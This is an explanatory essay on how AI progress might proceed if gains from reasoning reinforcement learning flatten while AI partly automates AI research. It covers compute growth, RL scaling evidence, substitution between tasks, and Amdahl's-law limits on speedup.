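# Partial automation of AI research after gains from reasoning reinforcement learning flatten

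## What is the scenario, and what drives AI progress?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can write, reason and operate other software. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the strongest ones. These models have improved unusually fast since late 2024, in large part because of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In this method, a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Over the same period, the models became useful to the people who build them. By May 2026, Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

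In this scenario, progress from reasoning reinforcement learning ("reasoning RL") flattens, meaning that it falls back to the slower pace that growing computing power and ordinary research would deliver anyway. Models keep getting better, but less quickly. Meanwhile, AI speeds up AI research modestly, perhaps by some tens of percent, perhaps twofold, but people still have to do part of the work. It is an open question whether this speedup makes up for the slowdown, and whether it lasts.

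Two related scenarios are simpler. If reasoning RL keeps producing gains, AI assistance adds to progress that is already fast. If AI takes over all of AI research before reasoning RL slows, human labour no longer limits progress, and the slowdown may hardly matter. *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark) describes three futures: the trend stalls, efficiency gains compound while people set directions and judge results, or AI systems build their own successors. The flattening scenario combines a weaker form of the first future's stall with the second's division of labour. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, and in mid-2026 had not seen any of the curves it measures bend.

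By December 2026, no one had established a general flattening. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the length of tasks that models can complete, forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. But the most detailed look inside a laboratory, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggests that progress has not slowed yet. According to Cotra's summary of the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's AI capabilities advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

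### Effective compute

Models improve because developers train them with more computation and because researchers find ways to use it more efficiently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The paper defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

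Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If this year's training methods are three times as efficient as last year's, a model trained with them should perform like one trained last year with three times the compute.

The yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency, or "software progress", is harder to estimate than the growth of training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list others that reach up to tenfold a year when they include everything from pretraining to the final product.

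Suppose training compute grows 4 times a year and efficiency 3 times. Effective compute then grows 12 times, since the two multiply. To see how much each contributes, one has to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

ln 4 + ln 3 = 1.386 + 1.099 = 2.485 = ln 12.

Training compute accounts for 56 percent of yearly progress and software for 44 percent. Logarithms also suit the way capability grows with compute. Across many orders of magnitude, each multiplication of training compute by the same factor has raised scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, by roughly the same amount.

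If AI assistance doubles the rate of software progress and the growth of training compute is unchanged, efficiency grows 9-fold in a year and effective compute grows 36-fold. The logarithm of effective compute growth is then 3.584 instead of 2.485, so overall progress is 44 percent faster, well short of double. Had efficiency already been growing tenfold a year, the same doubling would have made overall progress 62 percent faster. Uncertainty about the rate of software progress therefore makes any estimate of how much AI assistance speeds up overall progress uncertain too.

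The product assumes that a better method improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale, but Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that it doesn't. Pretraining efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which most of the innovations tested gave small gains regardless of scale, totaling less than tenfold. Some of what is counted as software progress may therefore depend on training runs continuing to grow. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow software progress.

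### How reasoning RL works

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the second stage, reinforcement learning, as teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. For reasoning tasks, the model gets a problem, such as a mathematics question with a known answer, and produces many attempts with the working written out. A program checks the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the behaviour in successful attempts more likely and the behaviour in failed ones less likely. The research group Epoch AI points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model only for the final answer, not for good intermediate steps, yet the model learned to produce long chains of reasoning. The method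 depends on being able to check attempts quickly and at low cost. Software can judge thousands of attempted proofs in parallel, but a robot arm may need minutes for a single try at loading a dish, and someone must be paid to judge a video edit.

Reasoning RL counts as a software advance because it gets more capability out of a given pretraining run. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1, the company's first reasoning model, on three tests of science and mathematics. Reasoning RL is also a new use of compute. More computation spent on RL training yields better reasoning, and the finished model can use more computation on each problem by thinking longer, which helped earlier models such as GPT-4 very little. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, DeepSeek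 spent about $1 million on RL for R1, when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pretraining. A laboratory could therefore multiply its RL spending several times before its total bill changed much. Anyone who counts only pretraining compute will record the resulting jump in capability as software progress, though part of it came from buying more computation.

### What goes into AI research

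A small research project might start with a researcher who suspects that a model would learn mathematics better if it practised on easy problems first. Someone has to decide that the idea is worth trying ahead of the fifty others on the list. The project then requires writing the code, sorting the problems by difficulty, doing a few training runs on a small model with and without the new ordering, and analysing whether the difference is real or noise. Finally, someone has to decide whether to drop the idea, test it on a larger model, or build it into the next release.

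AI can already help at every stage of AI research, though unevenly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes its uses at each stage. Models can predict which of two research ideas will score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. They write and debug code, generate data, draw charts and spot patterns across runs. They might also monitor large training runs, which people now manage with rules of thumb and improvised fixes, but there is little data on how well models do this. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still well behind them at choosing goals.

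Three inputs go into such a project:

- Human labour, which matters most in choosing ideas, deciding which results to trust and settling what happens next.
- AI labour, which now does most of the coding and a growing part of the analysis. It runs on inference compute, the computation that trained models use when they work, so it has a price even when it takes nobody's time.
- Experiment compute, the computation for testing ideas, as distinct from training the model that the company releases. The trial runs on the small model draw on this.

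Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI put 10 percent of its 2024 research and development compute into final training runs and 90 percent into experiments. They found no figures for what laboratories spend on inference for research, but they quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic has begun to publish some figures on how much of its research is done by AI and where its compute goes, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

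More of one input to AI research is worth little if the others are missing. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that people with ideas but no chips never learn which ideas are good, and that chips sit idle or run pointless jobs if nobody supplies ideas to test. Economists call such inputs complements. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives the example of left and right shoes, since ten more left shoes are useless to someone with no more right ones. Butter and margarine, by contrast, are substitutes, because a cook who runs out of one can use the other.

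Most pairs of inputs can partly replace each other, and the elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily. If one input becomes one percent cheaper relative to the other, a buyer who wants the most output for the money shifts towards it, and σ is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes. Near 0, the buyer barely shifts, as with left and right shoes, and the scarcer input limits output. Above 1, the inputs replace each other readily. At exactly 1, a common assumption in models of AI research, more of either input always helps, but by less and less if the other stays fixed. σ also applies to tasks within a researcher's day. If coding and judgement are like left and right shoes, very fast coding soon leaves everyone waiting for judgement.

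### Three different speeds

Saying that AI makes research "four times faster" can mean very different things, and much of the disagreement about AI assistance comes from confusing them.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which people would have to work faster at everything, including thinking, typing and meetings, to get as much done without AI as they do with it. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for each day that passes outside. A tenfold uplift is worth much more than ten times the staff, because ten people do not get ten times as much done in an hour as one person. It is also worth much more than having AI do 90 percent of the work. Software speedup is the factor by which AI assistance raises the rate of software progress. Overall speedup is the corresponding factor for capability progress from all sources, including growth in training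 compute.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a Redwood Research response to a staff survey about an Anthropic model, Ryan Greenblatt works through an example in which researchers become 4 times as productive. Software progress becomes only about 2.15 times as fast, because experiment compute has not grown to match. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to software and one-third to larger training runs, which AI assistance does not change. Overall AI progress is therefore about 1.75 times as fast (two-thirds of 2.15, plus one-third).

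| Measure | What goes faster | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher uplift | People's work, at every task | 4 |
| Software speedup | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | about 2.15 |
| Overall speedup | Capability progress from all sources | about 1.75 |

At the growth rates used earlier, software supplies 44 percent of progress, so the same uplift would make overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

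In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 Anthropic research staff surveyed estimated that the model let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The next month, Anthropic wrote that AI had brought it "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress. Kwa suggests that these statements need not conflict, because the first describes people's output and the second describes the progress of the whole enterprise. But converting between the two is easy to get wrong, even for someone who draws the distinction. Kwa estimates that Anthropic would reach its doubling at an uplift of about 3.5, but in Greenblatt's formula that uplift doubles software progress. Anthropic's threshold refers to overall progress, which Redwood Research estimates would double at an uplift of about 5.3.

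## Why might the fast gains from reinforcement learning run out, and have they?

Reasoning RL improved models quickly in part because developers could raise the compute used for it much faster than their total spending. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with about ten times as much RL compute. No company can multiply its whole training budget tenfold every four months. In May 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in RL compute would therefore have to slow, perhaps within a year.

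### The low-base argument

The best public starting point was DeepSeek's R1, which scored about as well as o1. Epoch AI put R1's RL training at about 6 × 10²³ operations, a fifth of what DeepSeek had spent on pretraining the underlying model. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ operations, or about 170 times as much. Growing tenfold every four months, RL compute rises 1,000-fold in a year. If the largest runs grow fourfold in that year, RL gains on them by a factor of 250:

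log 170 / log 250 = 2.23 / 2.40 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

Counting from R1's release in January 2025, RL compute would match that of the largest training runs around the end of that year. It would take 8 months if RL compute grew tenfold every three months, and 15 months if it grew tenfold every five months.

The starting point has only a modest effect on the timing. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL training of R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, at 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. Starting from that figure instead of a fifth delays the meeting point by less than four months.

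Once RL takes up a large part of the compute budget, RL compute can grow only as fast as that budget, about fourfold a year. The curves that OpenAI and DeepSeek had published suggested that each tenfold increase in RL compute raises scores by a similar amount. Growth of 1,000-fold a year is three tenfold increases, while fourfold growth is only 0.6 of one, so the yearly gain from added RL compute would drop to a fifth of what it had been, even if RL worked as well as ever. Epoch AI also said progress might stay fast because better data and algorithms, not compute, may have produced most of the gains.

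Epoch AI's forecast about compute has held up fairly well, though the evidence is thin. The philosopher Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) cites a chart that Elon Musk's company xAI showed in July 2025, two months after the forecast. The chart suggests that xAI used as much compute on RL as on pretraining for its model Grok 4. In November 2025, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model. This is weaker evidence because it doesn't cover the largest training runs. Epoch AI also suggested that progress in reasoning models might then slow, but no overall measure of capability has shown a slowdown so far.

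### Ord's estimate

Ord thinks the budget is only part of the problem. He estimates that a developer needs about 10,000 times more RL compute to get the same improvement as from 100 times more inference compute.

The estimate comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. Letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score from about 20 percent to 80, while 100 times more RL training raised it from about 33 percent to 66. The slope for RL training is roughly half as steep, so the same improvement takes four tenfold increases in compute (10,000-fold) instead of two (100-fold).

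Ord's figure is a round number. At 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute, a 60-point rise takes 3.6 tenfold steps, or about 4,300 times more compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 shows a rise from about 26 to 88 percent over four tenfold steps. At that rate, a 60-point rise takes about 7,400 times more compute. Because the slope determines an exponent, a small error in reading the chart greatly changes the estimate.

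Ord also compared successive models. o3 needed about a third as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to match o1's performance, which fits the estimate that ten times more RL compute is worth three times more inference. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on tests of software engineering and graduate-level science. This supports the estimate only if OpenAI again raised RL compute tenfold, which Ord assumes.

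Poor returns hardly mattered while RL was cheap. The table follows Ord's reasoning and sets pretraining compute at 1.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Rise in the total for the next tenfold step in RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.09-fold |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.8-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 5.5-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 9.2-fold |

A developer that already uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining needs 5.5 times its current total training compute for the next step. If its compute grows fourfold a year, that takes about 15 months.

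Ord estimates that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL compute. Each such jump took about 100 times more pretraining compute, which other researchers had equated with roughly 1,000 times more inference. By Ord's reckoning, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so 1,000 becomes 1,000,000. This is the weakest part of the argument, since it combines two rough conversions and extends them far beyond the range anyone has measured.

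### Objections to the estimate

In *How well does RL scale*, a long online forum discussion of Ord's essay, one commenter doubted that RL and longer thinking are interchangeable. If they were, Grok 4 before its RL training should match the finished model when it runs for 100 times longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) similarly argues that RL enables models to do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of thinking. Ord agreed that RL makes much longer reasoning useful, but considers this the main problem, because a developer pays for training once and for long answers every time someone uses the model. He doubts that consumers who pay about a dollar a day would accept much more than a tenfold increase. The commenter expects people to pay more because the models will do longer and more valuable tasks.

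Another objection is to Ord's explanation for the shallow slope, which linked it to how little a model learns from RL, where a long attempt may earn only a single right-or-wrong verdict. If RL is less efficient than pretraining by a constant factor, its curve shifts sideways without changing slope. For the slope to be shallower, learning must become less efficient as training goes on.

Longer answers could have this effect. During R1's training, the average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the compute per step grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. 100 times more compute then allows only 10 times more steps, which would halve the slope. Ord accepted that this could explain part of the result. Developers might reduce the effect by limiting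 the length of answers.

The same commenter argued that developers had neglected data because, while RL compute was cheap, training longer on existing tasks was easier than collecting better ones. As compute becomes the larger expense, spending on tasks becomes more worthwhile, and the returns should improve. The commenter guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain, while Ord's figures imply 3 times as many.

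Epoch AI considers the data too limited for strong conclusions. It objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, although Ord found a version with relative numbers that confirms the hundredfold range. Its other objections are stronger. The slopes are based on a few data points, and OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a small part of the total cost. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a better training method had more than twice the slope of a common older one.

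Inference is also getting cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. That December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million tokens to reach about the same score. Its price per token was higher, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months.

Ord is probably right that RL could not keep producing large gains from relatively little compute. The 10,000-fold figure comes from one company's early methods on one kind of test, so it is a poor guide to how much compute RL needs now.

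### Measured scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts performance from compute. Researchers have had good ones for pretraining for years, but those for RL are new. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by a single chip, to find one. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on about 53,000 mathematics problems, set 1,000 aside for testing, and fitted the pass rate R to an S-shaped curve:

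R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is RL compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times as much compute as C_mid brings the model to 91 percent of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase brings it only to 99 percent. Around its middle, the curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's charts could therefore show the middle of such a curve, as Ord also assumes. If they do, we can't tell from them how far away the ceiling is.

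The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run. When they continued the run to 100,000, performance closely followed the curve's prediction.

But the ceiling depended on the training method. Using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers slowed early learning but led to a higher ceiling, and so did using more problems in each training step. A larger model did much better still, overtaking the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute. So when gains level off in one setup, the limit may come from the laboratory's method rather than from RL itself. AI assistance could help with the research needed to find a better method.

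Pretraining also affects how much RL can achieve. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where a computer can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then used RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it got the whole solution right. From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they derived a joint law:

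R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next move. N is the number of parameters, T is the amount of pretraining data, and C_ref is a fixed reference level of compute. The first term gives the performance at that reference level, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Better pretraining improved both, though g depended mainly on the amount of pretraining data and only weakly on model size.

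This makes the low-base argument slightly less pessimistic. When total budgets grow, pretraining grows too, and each step of RL may improve the model more. The best share of compute for RL also rose with the budget, from 5 to 32 percent for a 20-million-parameter model. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics.

Their law has no ceiling because they chose a straight line, and they chose it because most of their runs were too short to show where the gains level off. The law is therefore not evidence that RL can keep improving models indefinitely. There were also hints of a limit. RL made the models much better at solving a puzzle on the first try, but the larger models hardly improved at solving it at least once in 16 tries. On hard puzzles, training sometimes brought out good moves that the model had almost never considered,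 and sometimes strengthened bad ones. If RL mostly makes models more reliable at what they can already do sometimes, its gains will shrink as the models become reliable.

The same progress can also look steady or flat depending on how it is measured. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small game-playing programs without pretraining. Average game scores were hard to predict, but chess-style ratings rose steadily, by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in one game and 224 in the other. Such ratings can rise indefinitely, while a pass rate has to level off at or below 100 percent. In one of the games, the best model size at first shrank as compute grew, and the researchers argue that reliable scaling laws need not exist for every kind of task.

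Small experiments like these are useful for studying how RL works, because researchers can change one thing at a time and let the runs finish. They make it plausible that frontier models face ceilings too, and that better methods and pretraining can raise them, but they can't show where those ceilings are. The chess experiments used at most about 10²⁰ operations for RL, a millionth of a frontier training run. Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same set of mathematics problems, while Anthropic has thousands of different training environments, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report.

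### Three kinds of flattening

Gains from reasoning RL could flatten for three different reasons, and each has a different remedy.

Epoch AI argues that RL compute can no longer grow faster than total training compute, a limit that applies even if RL works as well as before. The limit can still rise for a while. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic may rapidly increase their share of the world's AI compute over the next few years, after which further growth would require an economic transformation. Epoch AI adds that developers may also need to spend compute on many experiments to find out which tasks and rewards work.

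**Diminishing returns.** Near the top of an S-curve, each tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance less than the one before. More compute helps little at that point, but a better method or a stronger pretrained model can raise the level at which performance plateaus.

**Developers may run short of useful tasks.** Training needs problems that a model solves some of the time. In the method that Khatri and colleagues started from, the model tries each problem 16 times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the average. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. The researchers reached a higher performance ceiling by permanently dropping problems that the model solved at least 90 percent of the time. A fixed collection therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and developers have to keep finding harder problems with answers that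 a computer can check. The problems must also be sound. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. AI could ease the shortage by helping to build new tasks.

These can occur together. A company short of good tasks may train longer on old ones, and from outside this looks like diminishing returns.

### Have the gains run out?

Overall measures of capability show no sign that the gains have run out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. RL is likely one cause but probably not the only one, since the speedup began months before OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the speedup may be smaller where answers are hard to check, because the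 available benchmarks lean towards programming and mathematics.

Progress then seems to have become faster still. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes the first fast gains from reasoning RL, so a general flattening should have brought the figure below 1. METR also saw no strong diminishing returns, but it warns that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

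Publicly available models have also kept improving. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 percent and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 87.6 percent, according to Digital Applied. The newer model failed on about a third fewer problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the skills that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

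None of this isolates the effect of RL, because models also improve through pretraining and longer thinking. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that letting models use more compute during a test changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. AI assistance could also be hiding a slowdown in RL by speeding up everything else, and researchers disagree about what caused Anthropic's faster progress.

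The most direct public evidence on RL returns comes from Kaplan, who compared models' pretraining loss with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. RL does not affect this loss, so any difference in capability between two models with the same loss must come from something else. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but 凤凰网科技 gives their scores as 127 and 142.5. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a column by 极客慢生活 (2026), gives o3's score as 149, also at nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss and so a stronger base, reached only 137.

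These scores allow a rough test for diminishing returns. OpenAI's training chart covers about three tenfold increases in RL compute for o1 and one more for o3. Scores rose about 5 points per tenfold increase from GPT-4o to o1 and 6.5 points from o1 to o3, so returns had not started to fall by o3. The test is crude because OpenAI surely changed other things between these models and because the first point on its chart is not GPT-4o. It also ends in 2025, and no laboratory has published the figures needed to extend it to the models of late 2026.

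As of December 2026, then, no one has observed a general flattening. The budget limit has probably reached some developers, since xAI seems to have matched its pretraining compute with RL more than a year ago, yet overall progress has not slowed. Whether returns to RL itself are falling is unknown outside the laboratories. One weak release would not settle the matter, and neither would a benchmark on which the best models are already close to a perfect score. Better signs of flattening would be:

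- Growth in the best ECI scores falls back towards its pace before 2024 and stays there for a year or so, with models using similar amounts of inference compute.
- Developers report that RL compute has grown no faster than total training compute over several model generations, and capability gains slow at the same time.
- Among models with the same pretraining loss and the same inference budget, a tenfold increase in RL compute adds clearly less than the previous one did, even after developers have tried new training methods.
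- Models always solve or always fail a growing share of the available training tasks, and progress in mathematics and programming slows although developers keep adding compute.

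## How much faster can research go while people still do part of it?

If reasoning RL falls back to an ordinary pace, AI assistance would have to make up the difference while people still do part of the research. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described a similar problem with computers. Extra processors speed up only some parts of a program, and the rest take as long as before. Anthropic applies his argument, now called Amdahl's law, to its own work, where speeding up one step often just moves the bottleneck to another.

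### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes a researcher ten days: eight for writing code, running it and analysing the output, and two for choosing the idea and interpreting the result. If AI does the eight days' work ten times as fast, that part takes 0.8 days. The other two days don't change, so the project takes 2.8 days and the researcher finishes projects about 3.6 times as fast.

To get the general formula, set the original time to 1. Let p be the share of that time that AI takes over, and s the factor by which AI speeds it up. The manual part still takes 1 − p, and the automated part takes p/s. Speed is the inverse of time, so:

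speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if s is unlimited, the manual part remains, and the speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p).

| Share of work automated (p) | Speedup if AI is 10 times as fast | Speedup if AI is unlimitedly fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 20 |

Once AI is fairly fast, automating more of the work speeds up research more than making the AI faster. If AI does 80 percent of the work at ten times human speed, research goes 3.6 times as fast as it would with people alone. Unlimited AI speed would raise that to 5 times, while automating 95 percent of the work at the same tenfold speed would raise it to 6.9 times.

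These figures are researcher uplifts, so the software speedup would be smaller.

The law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but AI changes the list. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so nobody would have done it. Such work can make AI's share of the work look large while the original projects go no faster. If a team does 100 hours of planned work and AI adds 100 hours of unplanned chores, AI does half of all the work, but the speedup on the team's original tasks is 1.

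The estimate from Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same tasks in the same proportions, and that nobody changes how they work. But a researcher who can get code with very little effort may try ten versions of an idea instead of two, which can raise the gain above the estimate. The same researcher may also have to spend an hour checking code that they would once have written and understood themselves, which lowers the gain.

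### Moving people and replacing scarce work

The researcher in the example does every task, and starts on the next project as soon as AI frees up some time. But a laboratory may divide the work among specialists. Suppose half the staff write code, the other half judge ideas and results, and AI takes over all the coding. If the coders have nothing else to do, the judges get through the same number of projects as before, and the speedup is 1. It reaches Amdahl's limit of 2 only if the coders start judging too, and do it as well as the existing judges.

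*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also allows for plentiful work partly replacing scarce work. Many economic models of research combine all researchers into a single quantity. In these models, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead models research as a range of different tasks.

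In this model, people can do every task and AI can do a share α of them. On a task that AI can do, human and AI labour simply add up. L is the total amount of human labour, and X is the total amount of AI labour, measured by how many researchers it is worth. The laboratory divides both among the tasks in the way that produces the most research. If r(i) is the labour that goes into task i, total research capacity is:

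R = [ ∫ r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli takes to be between 0 and 1. This makes the exponent (σ−1)/σ negative, so a task with very little labour adds a lot to the integral and lowers R, while a task with abundant labour adds almost nothing.

If AI labour is unlimited, the automated tasks drop out of the integral. All the people work on the remaining share, 1−α, so each of those tasks gets L/(1−α) of labour instead of L. Putting this into the formula gives the ceiling on research capacity:

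R_max = [ (1−α) × (L/(1−α))^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1)) = L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0, where no task can make up for another, the ceiling is L/(1−α), which is Amdahl's limit of 1/(1−p) with α as the automated share. At σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption, the exponent on (1−α) is −2.56, so with half the tasks automated the ceiling is 2^2.56, or about 5.9 times what people could do alone.

The ceiling is the product of two gains. People moving to the remaining tasks contribute 1/(1−α), and plentiful work standing in for scarce work contributes (1−α)^(−σ/(1−σ)). With half the tasks automated and unlimited AI labour, the two combine as follows:

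| | People stay at their old tasks | People move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement between tasks (σ = 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Some replacement (σ = 0.61) | 3.0 | 5.9 |

A laboratory that is short of judgement might, for instance, test all ten candidate ideas instead of thinking hard about which three to test. Easy coding and analysis then make up for some of the missing judgement, as long as the laboratory has enough compute to run the tests.

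The value of σ is the weak point. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of the whole economy, and similar models are based on how capital replaces labour in general. No one has measured σ between tasks inside an AI laboratory. With half the tasks automated, the ceiling is 5.9 at σ = 0.61, but it runs from 2 to 59 across Tadepalli's range for σ of 0 to 0.83.

### How much AI labour the ceiling requires

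With 95 percent of tasks automated and σ = 0.61, the ceiling is about 2,170. No laboratory would approach it without an enormous amount of AI labour, because research capacity in the model can never exceed L + X, the sum of human and AI labour. If a company has 100 researchers and AI labour worth another 100, its capacity is at most that of 200 researchers, however many tasks AI can do. Automating more tasks spreads the same AI labour more thinly, and past a certain point people do best to go back to helping with the automated tasks.

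While AI labour is the more plentiful of the two on the tasks it can do (α below X/(L+X)), the full formula is:

R = [ α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Beyond that point, R = L + X. The table shows research capacity for σ = 0.61 as a multiple of what people could do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do (α) | AI labour equal to human labour | 10 times human labour | 100 times | Unlimited |
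|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 9.9 | 32.5 | 62 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 11 | 91 | about 2,170 |

With half the tasks automated, AI labour worth ten times the human staff brings a laboratory most of the way to the maximum uplift. With 95 percent automated, the same amount of AI labour gives only half a percent of the maximum. An uplift of 2 could therefore mean that AI can do few tasks, or that it can do nearly all of them but the company can't afford to run much of it.

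*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives the only public figure for the quantity of AI labour. It reports that in August 2026, AI agents working interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. If an agent's hour were worth as much as an employee's, the model would give an uplift of 3.8 with half the tasks automated. But hours are a poor measure of labour, because agents may type faster than people and still waste hours on a wrong approach.

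The share of tasks that AI can do is also changing. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the length of task that models can complete automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Starting from 50 percent, the manual share would fall to 20 percent after one doubling and 8 percent after two. The estimate assumes that only length makes a task hard for AI, and it is based on 96 software and research tasks that METR timed skilled professionals doing. Choosing next year's research direction is unlike those tasks and may stay manual for reasons that have little to do with how long it takes.

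### The dispute over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, assumed that AI would make AI research 5 times as fast once it could do all the coding, and 25 times as fast once it could do the whole job of the best human researcher. For later stages, it assumed speedups of 250 and 2,000 times. In the spring of 2025, a critic objected in the essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* that speedups this large are possible only if AI accelerates practically every detail of the work.

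The critic pointed out that building a model takes much more than designing and analysing experiments. People also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and informally check how a model behaves. Suppose there are 200 such activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the work, and AI doesn't help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast, however good AI is at the other 190.

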